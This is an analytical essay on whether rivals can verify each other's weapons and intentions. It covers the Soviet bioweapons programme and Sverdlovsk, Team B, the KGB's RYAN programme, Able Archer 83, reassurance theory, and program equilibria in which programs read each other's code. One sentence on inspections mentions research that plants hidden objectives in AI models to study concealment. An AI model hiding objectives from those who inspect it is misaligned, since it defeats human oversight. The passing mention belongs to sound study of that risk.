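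Biopreparat was officially a civilian body, but it answered to a directorate of the General Staff. Its cover story was easy to believe because the Soviet Union already had a large industry using microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Biopreparat also did defensive research, which the Convention allowed. Seven or eight of the programme's plants existed mainly to begin production within a year if Moscow expected a major war. An inspector visiting one of them in peacetime might have found much spare capacity but no weapons, because Moscow had not yet ordered production.

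The programme was also secret from many of its own staff. According to Zilinskas, it had a higher classification than the nuclear programme, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. When he and Leitenberg later asked former scientists how the military had meant to use the weapons, the scientists could offer only educated guesses. An inspector who persuaded the staff to talk freely would have learned a lot about their research but little about Soviet intentions.

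### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals, now Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports at least 68 deaths. Many of the victims worked at a ceramics factory near a military site called Compound 19. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister.

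The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The explanation was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

The American agencies drew their conclusions cautiously. In October 1979 the CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame an illegal store of weapons material. During 1980 it came to see the evidence for a military accident as circumstantial but compelling. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that an illegal store was likely, but could not confirm that anyone was producing weapons. A working group considered it highly probable that the Soviet military still held anthrax for use in war, but only possible that it still had an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk.

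Because the deaths had continued for nearly two months, the analysts supposed that some victims had breathed in spores and others had later eaten infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long advocated a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA. He doubted the mostly second-hand reports behind the theory because he saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. A separate US charge, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their explanation.

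He changed his mind after going there. Russia let his team into the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Older research, which both sides of the argument had overlooked, indicated that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, so a second route of infection was not needed to explain why the deaths went on so long. The team also mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. The intelligence agencies had been right about the source of the outbreak, but they were probably wrong that meat had also spread the infection.

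The visits did not settle whether the work at Compound 19 had been illegal. Meselson estimated that only a tiny amount of anthrax had escaped, little enough to have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought his figure absurdly low. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

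### Defectors, visits and an admission

Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, both say late October.

Hoffman, an American journalist, obtained internal Soviet papers on what happened next. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and telling it that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before, and a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording a day later. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. (Leitenberg dates the protest to March, but Hoffman has a Soviet official's notes of the meeting.)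 The Politburo member responsible for military industry then sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had a prepared answer for his American counterpart: "We have no biological weapons."

American and British experts first visited parts of the programme in January 1991, after long negotiations. They could compare what they saw with Pasechnik's account and, according to Hoffman, they left more suspicious than before. But Soviet leaders kept denying that the programme existed.

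In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and was now president of Russia, told President Bush that the American accusations were true. He repeated this in public that spring. In September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on how to arrange this until the talks ended in 1996. Zilinskas reported in 2016 that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders and that under Putin Russia had gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

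### A silo and a fermenter

Even invited inspectors would have had trouble telling what many of these plants were for. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so they compare technologies on two more precise properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Integration determines how much else inspectors will learn while looking.

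A missile silo and a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, differ on both.

| | Missile silo | Fermenter |
|---|---|---|
| Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | Usually, even from a satellite. By the 1970s, civilian rockets left from large above-ground pads. | Often not, even from inside the building. The same tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. |
| How quickly could a civilian version become a military one? | Slowly, and with visible construction. | Possibly quickly, with little change to the building. |
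| How widely do industry and the armed forces use it? | Long-range rockets have a few specialised uses. | Industry uses it widely. Few military units handle biological weapons. |
| What else might an inspector learn? | Mostly facts about missiles. | Trade secrets and details of defensive research. |

Suppose an inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to be civilian or a cover for weapons work. She finds large fermenters, strict safety measures and armed guards. If 90 per cent of weapons plants and 60 per cent of civilian plants that handle dangerous diseases have these features, the chance that she is in a weapons plant rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose she finds a silo at a site that is equally likely to be a missile base or a space centre. If 95 per cent of missile bases but only 1 per cent of space centres have silos, the chance that she is at a missile base rises from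 50 to 99 per cent.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They place biotechnology since 1953 in it, along with drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider deeply flawed because of its verification problems.

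Vaynman and Volpe's theory changes the explanation of the missile agreements. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so satellite photographs could reveal a site but not its purpose. Later the missiles went into silos and the space rockets grew larger. Vaynman's earlier work with Coe attributed SALT I to better satellite photography, whereas she and Volpe stress that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably mattered, since better photographs would not have helped much if the launch sites had still looked the same.

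The talks on anti-satellite weapons are good evidence for the theory. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons, partly because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failure, because during the last of these attempts the same two governments were setting up inspections under the INF Treaty.

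Chemical weapons are harder for the theory to explain. They too are a military speciality based on a vast civilian industry, but in 1993 governments agreed to a treaty with inspections, though chemical companies helped to limit those inspections to protect their trade secrets. Negotiations to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention broke down in 2001. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the main American objections were that the protocol would not verify compliance effectively, would give cheats political cover, and would expose confidential information from companies and defensive laboratories. These objections fit the theory well, but Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, and notes that in August 2026 the Convention still had no standing system of verification. The technology seems to have made an agreement harder but not impossible.

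### What better access would have cured

The lack of inspections was the easiest failure to fix. Western scientists and officials argued about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade before two visits by Meselson's team settled the main question. A visit in 1980 might not have gone as well, because the team later went with the permission of a government that had already confessed. In April 1980 American diplomats suspected that Moscow wanted a World Health Organization inquiry that would keep foreign specialists out of the city.

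Better access would have resolved only some of the ambiguity in the evidence. It could show whether victims had inhaled anthrax or eaten it, but not always whether research was defensive or offensive, because that depends partly on purpose. In the 1990s, American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and Leitenberg thinks the long and friendly access this brought gave real assurance about those sites. Few governments would allow rivals that much access to working laboratories, because of the transparency–security trade-off.

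Deliberate concealment, which researchers have also studied by planting hidden objectives in AI models, would probably have survived ordinary inspections. A host that knows what inspectors are looking for can change what they find. In the example above, if the owners of weapons plants hid enough before each visit that only 60 per cent of the plants looked suspicious, the inspector would learn nothing from what she found. Inspections would still have made the deception harder and given insiders like Pasechnik someone to talk to. But after the Sverdlovsk accident, Moscow built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and an American team did not see it until 1995. Yeltsin had far more authority in Sverdlovsk than any foreign inspector would have had. He later said he had believed that the military scrapped its production facilities there after the outbreak, but that it had only moved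 the laboratories to another region.

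## Judging Soviet and American intentions, 1976–1989

Cold War treaties let inspectors measure missiles but did not give them access to leaders' private meetings. American and Soviet leaders had to infer each other's intentions from weapons, military writings, speeches and the reports of a few spies. The same evidence could support very different conclusions, as the CIA found in 1976 when it opened its files to a group of critics.

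### Team B

The American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint assessment of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Some outsiders, including members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, thought these estimates too relaxed. George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outside experts study the same secret data. The group that examined Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B and had twelve weeks to do its work. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the organisers chose people known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

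Team B began by complaining, reasonably, that analysts had written more about each type of Soviet missile than about why the Soviet Union was building so many, because satellites and listening posts collect evidence about weapons. But nobody can interpret a count of missiles without assuming something about their purpose. Team B argued that analysts who avoided the question ended up assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error known as mirror-imaging. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that Moscow wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack.

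The agencies' record gave this complaint some support. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of long-range missiles. A few years later they conceded that it might be aiming for equality, but they did not seriously consider that it might want superiority until 1974–75.

Team B then offered its own reading, based on Soviet military doctrine, which discussed how to win a nuclear war, and on Moscow's heavy spending on missiles, civil defence and hardened command posts. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders apparently believed they could fight and win such a war, that they wanted superiority in every branch of the armed forces, and that their final aim was world domination. It dismissed the idea that a history of invasions had left them anxious about their security. It also thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

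This reading is doubtful because a government preparing to survive a war it fears will buy many of the same things as a government planning to start one. Team B also chose not to assess American forces, although Soviet planners had to take them into account. At one point it treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system as a hint that one might already be in secret use, and an analyst who reasons this way will find a threat whatever the evidence shows.

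The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, accepted that outside reviews were legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it thought the panel represented only one segment of opinion and spent too much effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one. One-sided leaks to the press further reduced the exercise's value. Opinion is still divided, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and says some of the errors Team B identified persist today.

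Team B's own forecasts were poor. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976. The panel was right that the agencies had neglected Soviet intentions, but it had no reliable way to find out what those intentions were.

### What the KGB counted

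During the years that Team B had predicted would be dangerous, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs that the United States was about to attack. The KGB, the Soviet security service, went on alert in 1981 and began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and they believed that the balance of power was turning against them. The United States was developing more accurate missiles and planned to base Pershing IIs in West Germany from late 1983.

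In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses the archives of former Soviet allies to describe what RYAN was supposed to track. The indicators fell into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at government offices; officials suddenly leaving dinners; extra maintenance on nuclear missiles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering the Eastern bloc; embassies destroying documents |
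| Civil defence | Large blood drives; checks on fallout shelters; museums moving their collections to safety |
| Economic | Transfers of major assets to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Most of these indicators also appear in peacetime. The final list had 292. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any week for an innocent reason, independently of the others. An observer would then see about three false signs in an average week, and only about one week in twenty would have none. A military exercise makes the problem worse by setting off many indicators at once.

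Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could then mistake the volume of reports for evidence of danger.

The KGB also had a computer model for comparing Soviet and American strength. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and put Soviet power by 1984 at only 45 per cent of American power. The model was meant to warn Moscow when the Soviet Union was so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Like Team B, the model's designers were treating capability as evidence of intention, although American strength did not show that Washington wanted to use it.

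Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders relied on RYAN. Miles regards it as an unfinished research project. The KGB did not send instructions to some of its foreign posts until February 1983, and officials settled the list of indicators only in 1986. A month before the exercise that is said to have nearly caused a war, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions were still to come. The East German spymaster Markus Wolf thought it a waste of time. However, a CIA historical study (1997) concluded that the Soviet alert reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. The two views can both be true, since a frightened government may fund a warning system that its own experts distrust.

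### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In its scenario, NATO responded to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by firing a few nuclear weapons and then many more. NATO held such an exercise every year, but this one had new message formats and began with simulated moves from normal readiness to full alert. (Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November. A British intelligence report gave 2–11 November, but *War Scare* (2017), a letter reprinted by Unredacted, disputes the earlier start, citing a US Air Force report.)

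The main evidence that Able Archer 83 was dangerous is what Soviet forces did. Jones and colleagues list more than 36 intelligence flights, the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to their units, and a halt to nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of his own forces. When he retired in 1989, he asked in a memorandum what might have happened if he had.

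By then the official American view was that there had been no danger. In 1984 the intelligence agencies had said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not see a real risk of imminent war. Perroots's memorandum prompted a new inquiry, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Board's main criticism was that the agencies had chosen one explanation and explained away facts that did not fit it. It would have preferred them to consider whether Soviet leaders were pretending to be afraid in order to stop Western rearmament, exaggerating the threat because of quarrels at home, or really afraid, and to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if real fear was the least likely explanation,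 wrongly rejecting it could have led to nuclear war.

The same advisory board had pressed for Team B fourteen years earlier, and it again blamed mirror-imaging, this time for the opposite mistake. Team B thought American analysts had projected their own peaceful aims onto Moscow and so missed its aggression. The Board thought analysts knew the United States would not start a war, assumed Soviet leaders knew it too, and so missed those leaders' fear of an American attack. Analysts who are told to avoid mirror-imaging therefore still have to work out whether they are underestimating an adversary's aggression or its fear.

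Miles argues that nobody in the Soviet leadership considered a pre-emptive strike. Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the scenario in advance, and according to an East German report, it did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario moved to the use of nuclear weapons, when a government that feared a disguised attack should have been most worried. The halt in flying that Jones and colleagues describe lasted a day longer, which weakens this last argument only slightly.

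The claim that Moscow expected an attack comes largely from Gordievsky, who remembered urgent telegrams that nobody has found in the archives. Western reports that Soviet leaders were afraid are not proof by themselves. But retired Soviet officials had reasons to play down their alarm, and the KGB archives have never been generally open. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research institute, has published a report in which the CIA concedes that it does not know how far the war scare reflected real fear of imminent nuclear war.

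The evidence that the Politburo nearly ordered a strike is therefore weak, but the evidence that some Soviet units prepared for one is much stronger. A war might still have started without anyone planning it, because if Perroots had put his aircraft on alert, Soviet observers would have had real preparations to report.

### Gorbachev's troop cut

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, tried to persuade the West that his country was no longer a threat. In 1987 he accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army would need those units much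 more to invade West Germany than to defend itself.

American officials revised their views at different speeds. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. Reagan said no, and explained that he had been talking about "another time, another era". Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, had argued a few months earlier that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space to modernise, and that Soviet aims abroad had not fundamentally changed.

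The argument continued after the speech at the United Nations. Bush, who had approved Team B, became president in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. In April a National Intelligence Estimate recorded that some analysts saw the new policies as mostly tactical, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests. Its forecast was still that the Soviet Union would remain the West's main adversary. In May Bush said he wanted to move "beyond containment", but he asked for more evidence, including freedom for Eastern Europe to choose its own governments.

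That evidence came within months. Communist governments in Eastern Europe lost power in the second half of 1989, and the Soviet troops there did not intervene to save them. In December Bush met Gorbachev at Malta and offered him economic cooperation. The United States later signed large arms reductions, but it also kept NATO together and insisted that a united Germany belong to it. Washington had come to trust Gorbachev a good deal, but it still wanted protection in case it was wrong about him or he lost power.

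### Can a state prove that it means well?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever judge each other's intentions much better than this. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. The best evidence would be first-hand knowledge of what its leaders say and think in private, but they keep that from their rivals. Behaviour is public, but a hostile state may behave well while it waits for a better moment. Intentions can also change, so a correct judgement today may be wrong in a few years. He calls this position "intentions pessimism" in his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*.

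Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published his article. In their own work, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are more hopeful than Rosato. Kydd's theory of reassurance starts from the fact that some actions hurt a hostile state more than a friendly one. A government that wants to invade needs its river-crossing units, while a government that doesn't would lose little by giving them up. A reassuring gesture therefore has to involve a loss large enough to deter a hostile state from making it, but small enough for a friendly state to accept.

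Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet leadership is friendly. Let *p* be that probability, *a* the chance that a friendly leadership would take a certain action, and *b* the chance that a hostile one would. After seeing the action, the official should believe that the leadership is friendly with probability

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

The table applies this to three actions in turn, with invented values of *a* and *b*.

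| Action | Chance if friendly | Chance if hostile | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches about peace | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Cutting 500,000 troops | 60% | 20% | 58% |
| Letting allied governments fall | 50% | 2% | 97% |

Speeches are very weak evidence of Soviet intentions. The troop cut is stronger evidence, and letting the alliance collapse is nearly decisive, because a leadership that wanted to dominate Europe would almost never allow it.

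Rosato can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a hostile leadership might have cut its army to save money. If the chance of that was 50 per cent rather than 20, the cut would have raised the official's belief only from 31 to 35 per cent. Gates's theory of a breathing space was an argument of this kind, and it was defensible in 1988. It became much harder to defend after Moscow let its alliance collapse, since a state that wants to resume the contest later does not usually give up the territory it would fight from.

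Reagan's change of mind also counts against Rosato's view. Reagan had already softened by May 1988, when the Soviet army was still at full strength. Sceptics can say that Americans relaxed in 1990 and 1991 because the Soviet Union was collapsing and could no longer threaten them, whatever it intended, but that cannot explain Reagan's earlier change. Gorbachev's behaviour, and perhaps several long private meetings with him, seem to have helped change Reagan's mind.

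Bush's caution fits Rosato's argument better. Even after the most dramatic concessions of the Cold War, the Bush administration kept its alliances in case Soviet policy changed. But Rosato sets a high standard by asking whether states can be confident of each other's intentions. In Glaser's account, a government can cooperate without being certain, as long as it thinks good intentions are likely enough that the gains from a deal outweigh the risk of being wrong. Gorbachev succeeded by that standard, because agreements that Washington would have refused in 1983 were acceptable to it by 1990.

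### What direct access would have added

An American with access to Soviet leaders' private discussions in 1976 would have found that Team B was partly right about the military and probably wrong about the politicians. Team B had inferred the leadership's aims from books by military officers. The General Staff did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. But General Andrian Danilevich, its chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, later recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, was visibly frightened when he had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, and wanted to be sure that it was only an exercise.

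In 1983, Soviet access to American and NATO decision-making would have settled the question behind RYAN, because nobody in Washington was planning a surprise attack. Rupp came close to providing this access and reported that no attack was planned, but the KGB continued RYAN for years. Full access might also have worried Moscow, because NATO's intentions included a readiness to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe.

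Access to Gorbachev's discussions would have been most useful in early 1989, when Bush spent months on a policy review that a record of Politburo meetings might have settled in days. It would have shown Americans that Gorbachev was sincere, but they could not have used it to predict the next two years. In December 1988 he hoped to reform the socialist governments of Eastern Europe and had no plan to let them all fall, or to let East Germany join NATO. He decided how to respond later, as events forced him to.

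Even a leader whose own intentions are fixed cannot guarantee his successor's. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board warned in 1990 that nobody could know who would hold power in Moscow next, or whether they would understand that the United States did not want a war. If the Americans had been certain that Gorbachev was friendly, but there was a one-in-ten chance each year that a lasting hostile government would replace his, the chance of still facing a friendly government after five years would have been 59 per cent.

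This is a commitment problem, and better knowledge of Gorbachev could not have solved it. His troop cuts helped a little, because a successor would have needed time and money to rebuild the disbanded divisions, and the West would probably have seen it happening. In August 1991 a group of senior officials detained Gorbachev and tried to take power, but the coup failed after three days. Kryuchkov, one of the main organisers, had run KGB foreign intelligence during RYAN, and Gorbachev had since promoted him to head the whole KGB.

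## Programs that read each other's source code

Gorbachev could not bind his successors, but a computer program follows the same instructions until somebody replaces it. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked what rivals could agree on in a nearly ideal case for verifying intentions, where each rival hands its decision to a program that can read the other program's source code before acting.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

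Most of this research uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For two governments that have agreed to scrap a missile, cooperating could mean scrapping it and defecting could mean hiding it. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
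| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever B does, so game theorists say it dominates cooperating. The same is true for B, so if each player does what is best for themselves, both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

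This is a commitment problem, so knowing the other player's intention does not solve it. If A knew that B was certain to cooperate whatever A did, A would gain by defecting. A has a reason to cooperate only if B's choice depends on A's.

Some theorists think the two choices are linked even without inspection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to an argument from the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reason the same way and make the same choice, so each should choose as if choosing for both. The argument is controversial because A's decision has no effect on B. But if B's program can read A's, changing A's program can change what B's program does.

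### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in three earlier works, the first from 1984. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even when they play only once.

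Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any possible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 0 by always defecting. One equilibrium gives both players 2. In another, B always cooperates and A cooperates half the time, so A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. Reading each other's code lets the players enforce a deal, but they still have to agree on which one. If A's program accepts only the lopsided deal and B's accepts only the equal one, both get 0, which is the problem of incompatible demands that Clifton raised.

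CliqueBot is also fragile. If B's programmer adds a comment that doesn't affect how the program runs, the two texts no longer match and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two rivals could agree on a text in advance, or give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but then people would have to decide beforehand exactly which programs to cooperate with.

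### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could decide whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about what a program does.

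FairBot can search for a proof indefinitely, which no real program can do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", that considers only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. If only true statements can be proved from the axioms, neither FairBot nor DUPOC can cooperate with a program that defects against it.

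Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided the length limit is high enough. This result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and the other needs the same proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

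The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate", and the argument has four steps.

1. Suppose this statement had a proof short enough for the programs to find. Both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
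2. Step 1 relies only on what the source code says, so the proof system can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself.
4. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

Step 3 seems to produce a proof out of nothing. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which here is "if this sentence is provable, both programs will cooperate". If the sentence is provable, the system can prove both the sentence and that it is provable, and from these it can prove that the programs will cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, the programs cooperate, which is what the sentence claims. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so the sentence is provable and the programs do cooperate.

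The same argument can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues describe a counterpart to DUPOC called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD gets the worst payoff in the game.

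Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may get along mainly because they do not understand each other well, even though each would defect if it were sure that the other would. If they open their files to each other, both may become sure and defect. A government that would strike first only if it were certain of being attacked has a policy like CUPOD's. This is only an analogy, because no general staff acts on formal proofs, but it is a reason to doubt that openness always calms a crisis.

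DUPOC is far more robust than CliqueBot. FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. But DUPOC needs the other program's good behaviour to be easy to verify, and it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can check.

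### Cooperating by simulation

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if A's program simulates B's and B's simulates A's, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does.

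Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running another simulation, which ends the chain. The chain is therefore 20 programs long on average, and fewer than one in a hundred chains is longer than 100. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's move from the previous round. Here the players meet only once, so the program copies the opponent's move from a simulation instead.

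A rival cannot gain by submitting something less cooperative. If the rival's program cooperates with probability *x*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *y* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*. With the payoffs in the table, the rival gets

3*y* − *x* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*,

which increases with *x* as long as ε is below two thirds. The rival therefore does best by always cooperating, which brings it 2. If it always defects, it gets only 0.15 when ε is 0.05. Oesterheld's program loses 0.05 on average against such a rival, so it is slightly exploitable where DUPOC is not.

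Simulation lets a program predict another's move without understanding the reasons for it. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation-based programs treat two programs alike if they act the same way, however different their code. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, so rivals do not have to agree on a method.

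With more than two players, the method can set off a rapidly growing number of simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains that if each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the tenth generation would contain more than 600 simulations. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to larger groups, and to players with private information.

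Simulation also works only if a program behaves in the simulation as it would in the real game. This always holds in the formal model because a program's only input is the other program's source code, which is the same in both cases.

### What full access leaves open

A rival that can read every line of a program may still be unable to work out what the program will do. Rice's theorem states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a method could always tell whether a program will cooperate. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this limit among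 the practical obstacles to program equilibrium.

Some programs are predictable despite Rice's theorem. A program that cooperates with everyone is trivial to check, and an agent that wants others to trust it can choose a program they can analyse. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Rivals can also treat any program they cannot check as hostile, as DUPOC does. Arms control has used similar rules, such as START I's near-total ban on encrypting missile test signals.

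Proof searches also take time, so every real search needs a limit. Critch and colleagues consider a CUPOD that can read proofs of only 10 characters and is facing a program that always defects. It cooperates, because proving that its opponent defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. But a program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order will never get that far, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of just 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that real proof software searches far more efficiently, and that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first. A player seeking cooperation could also supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

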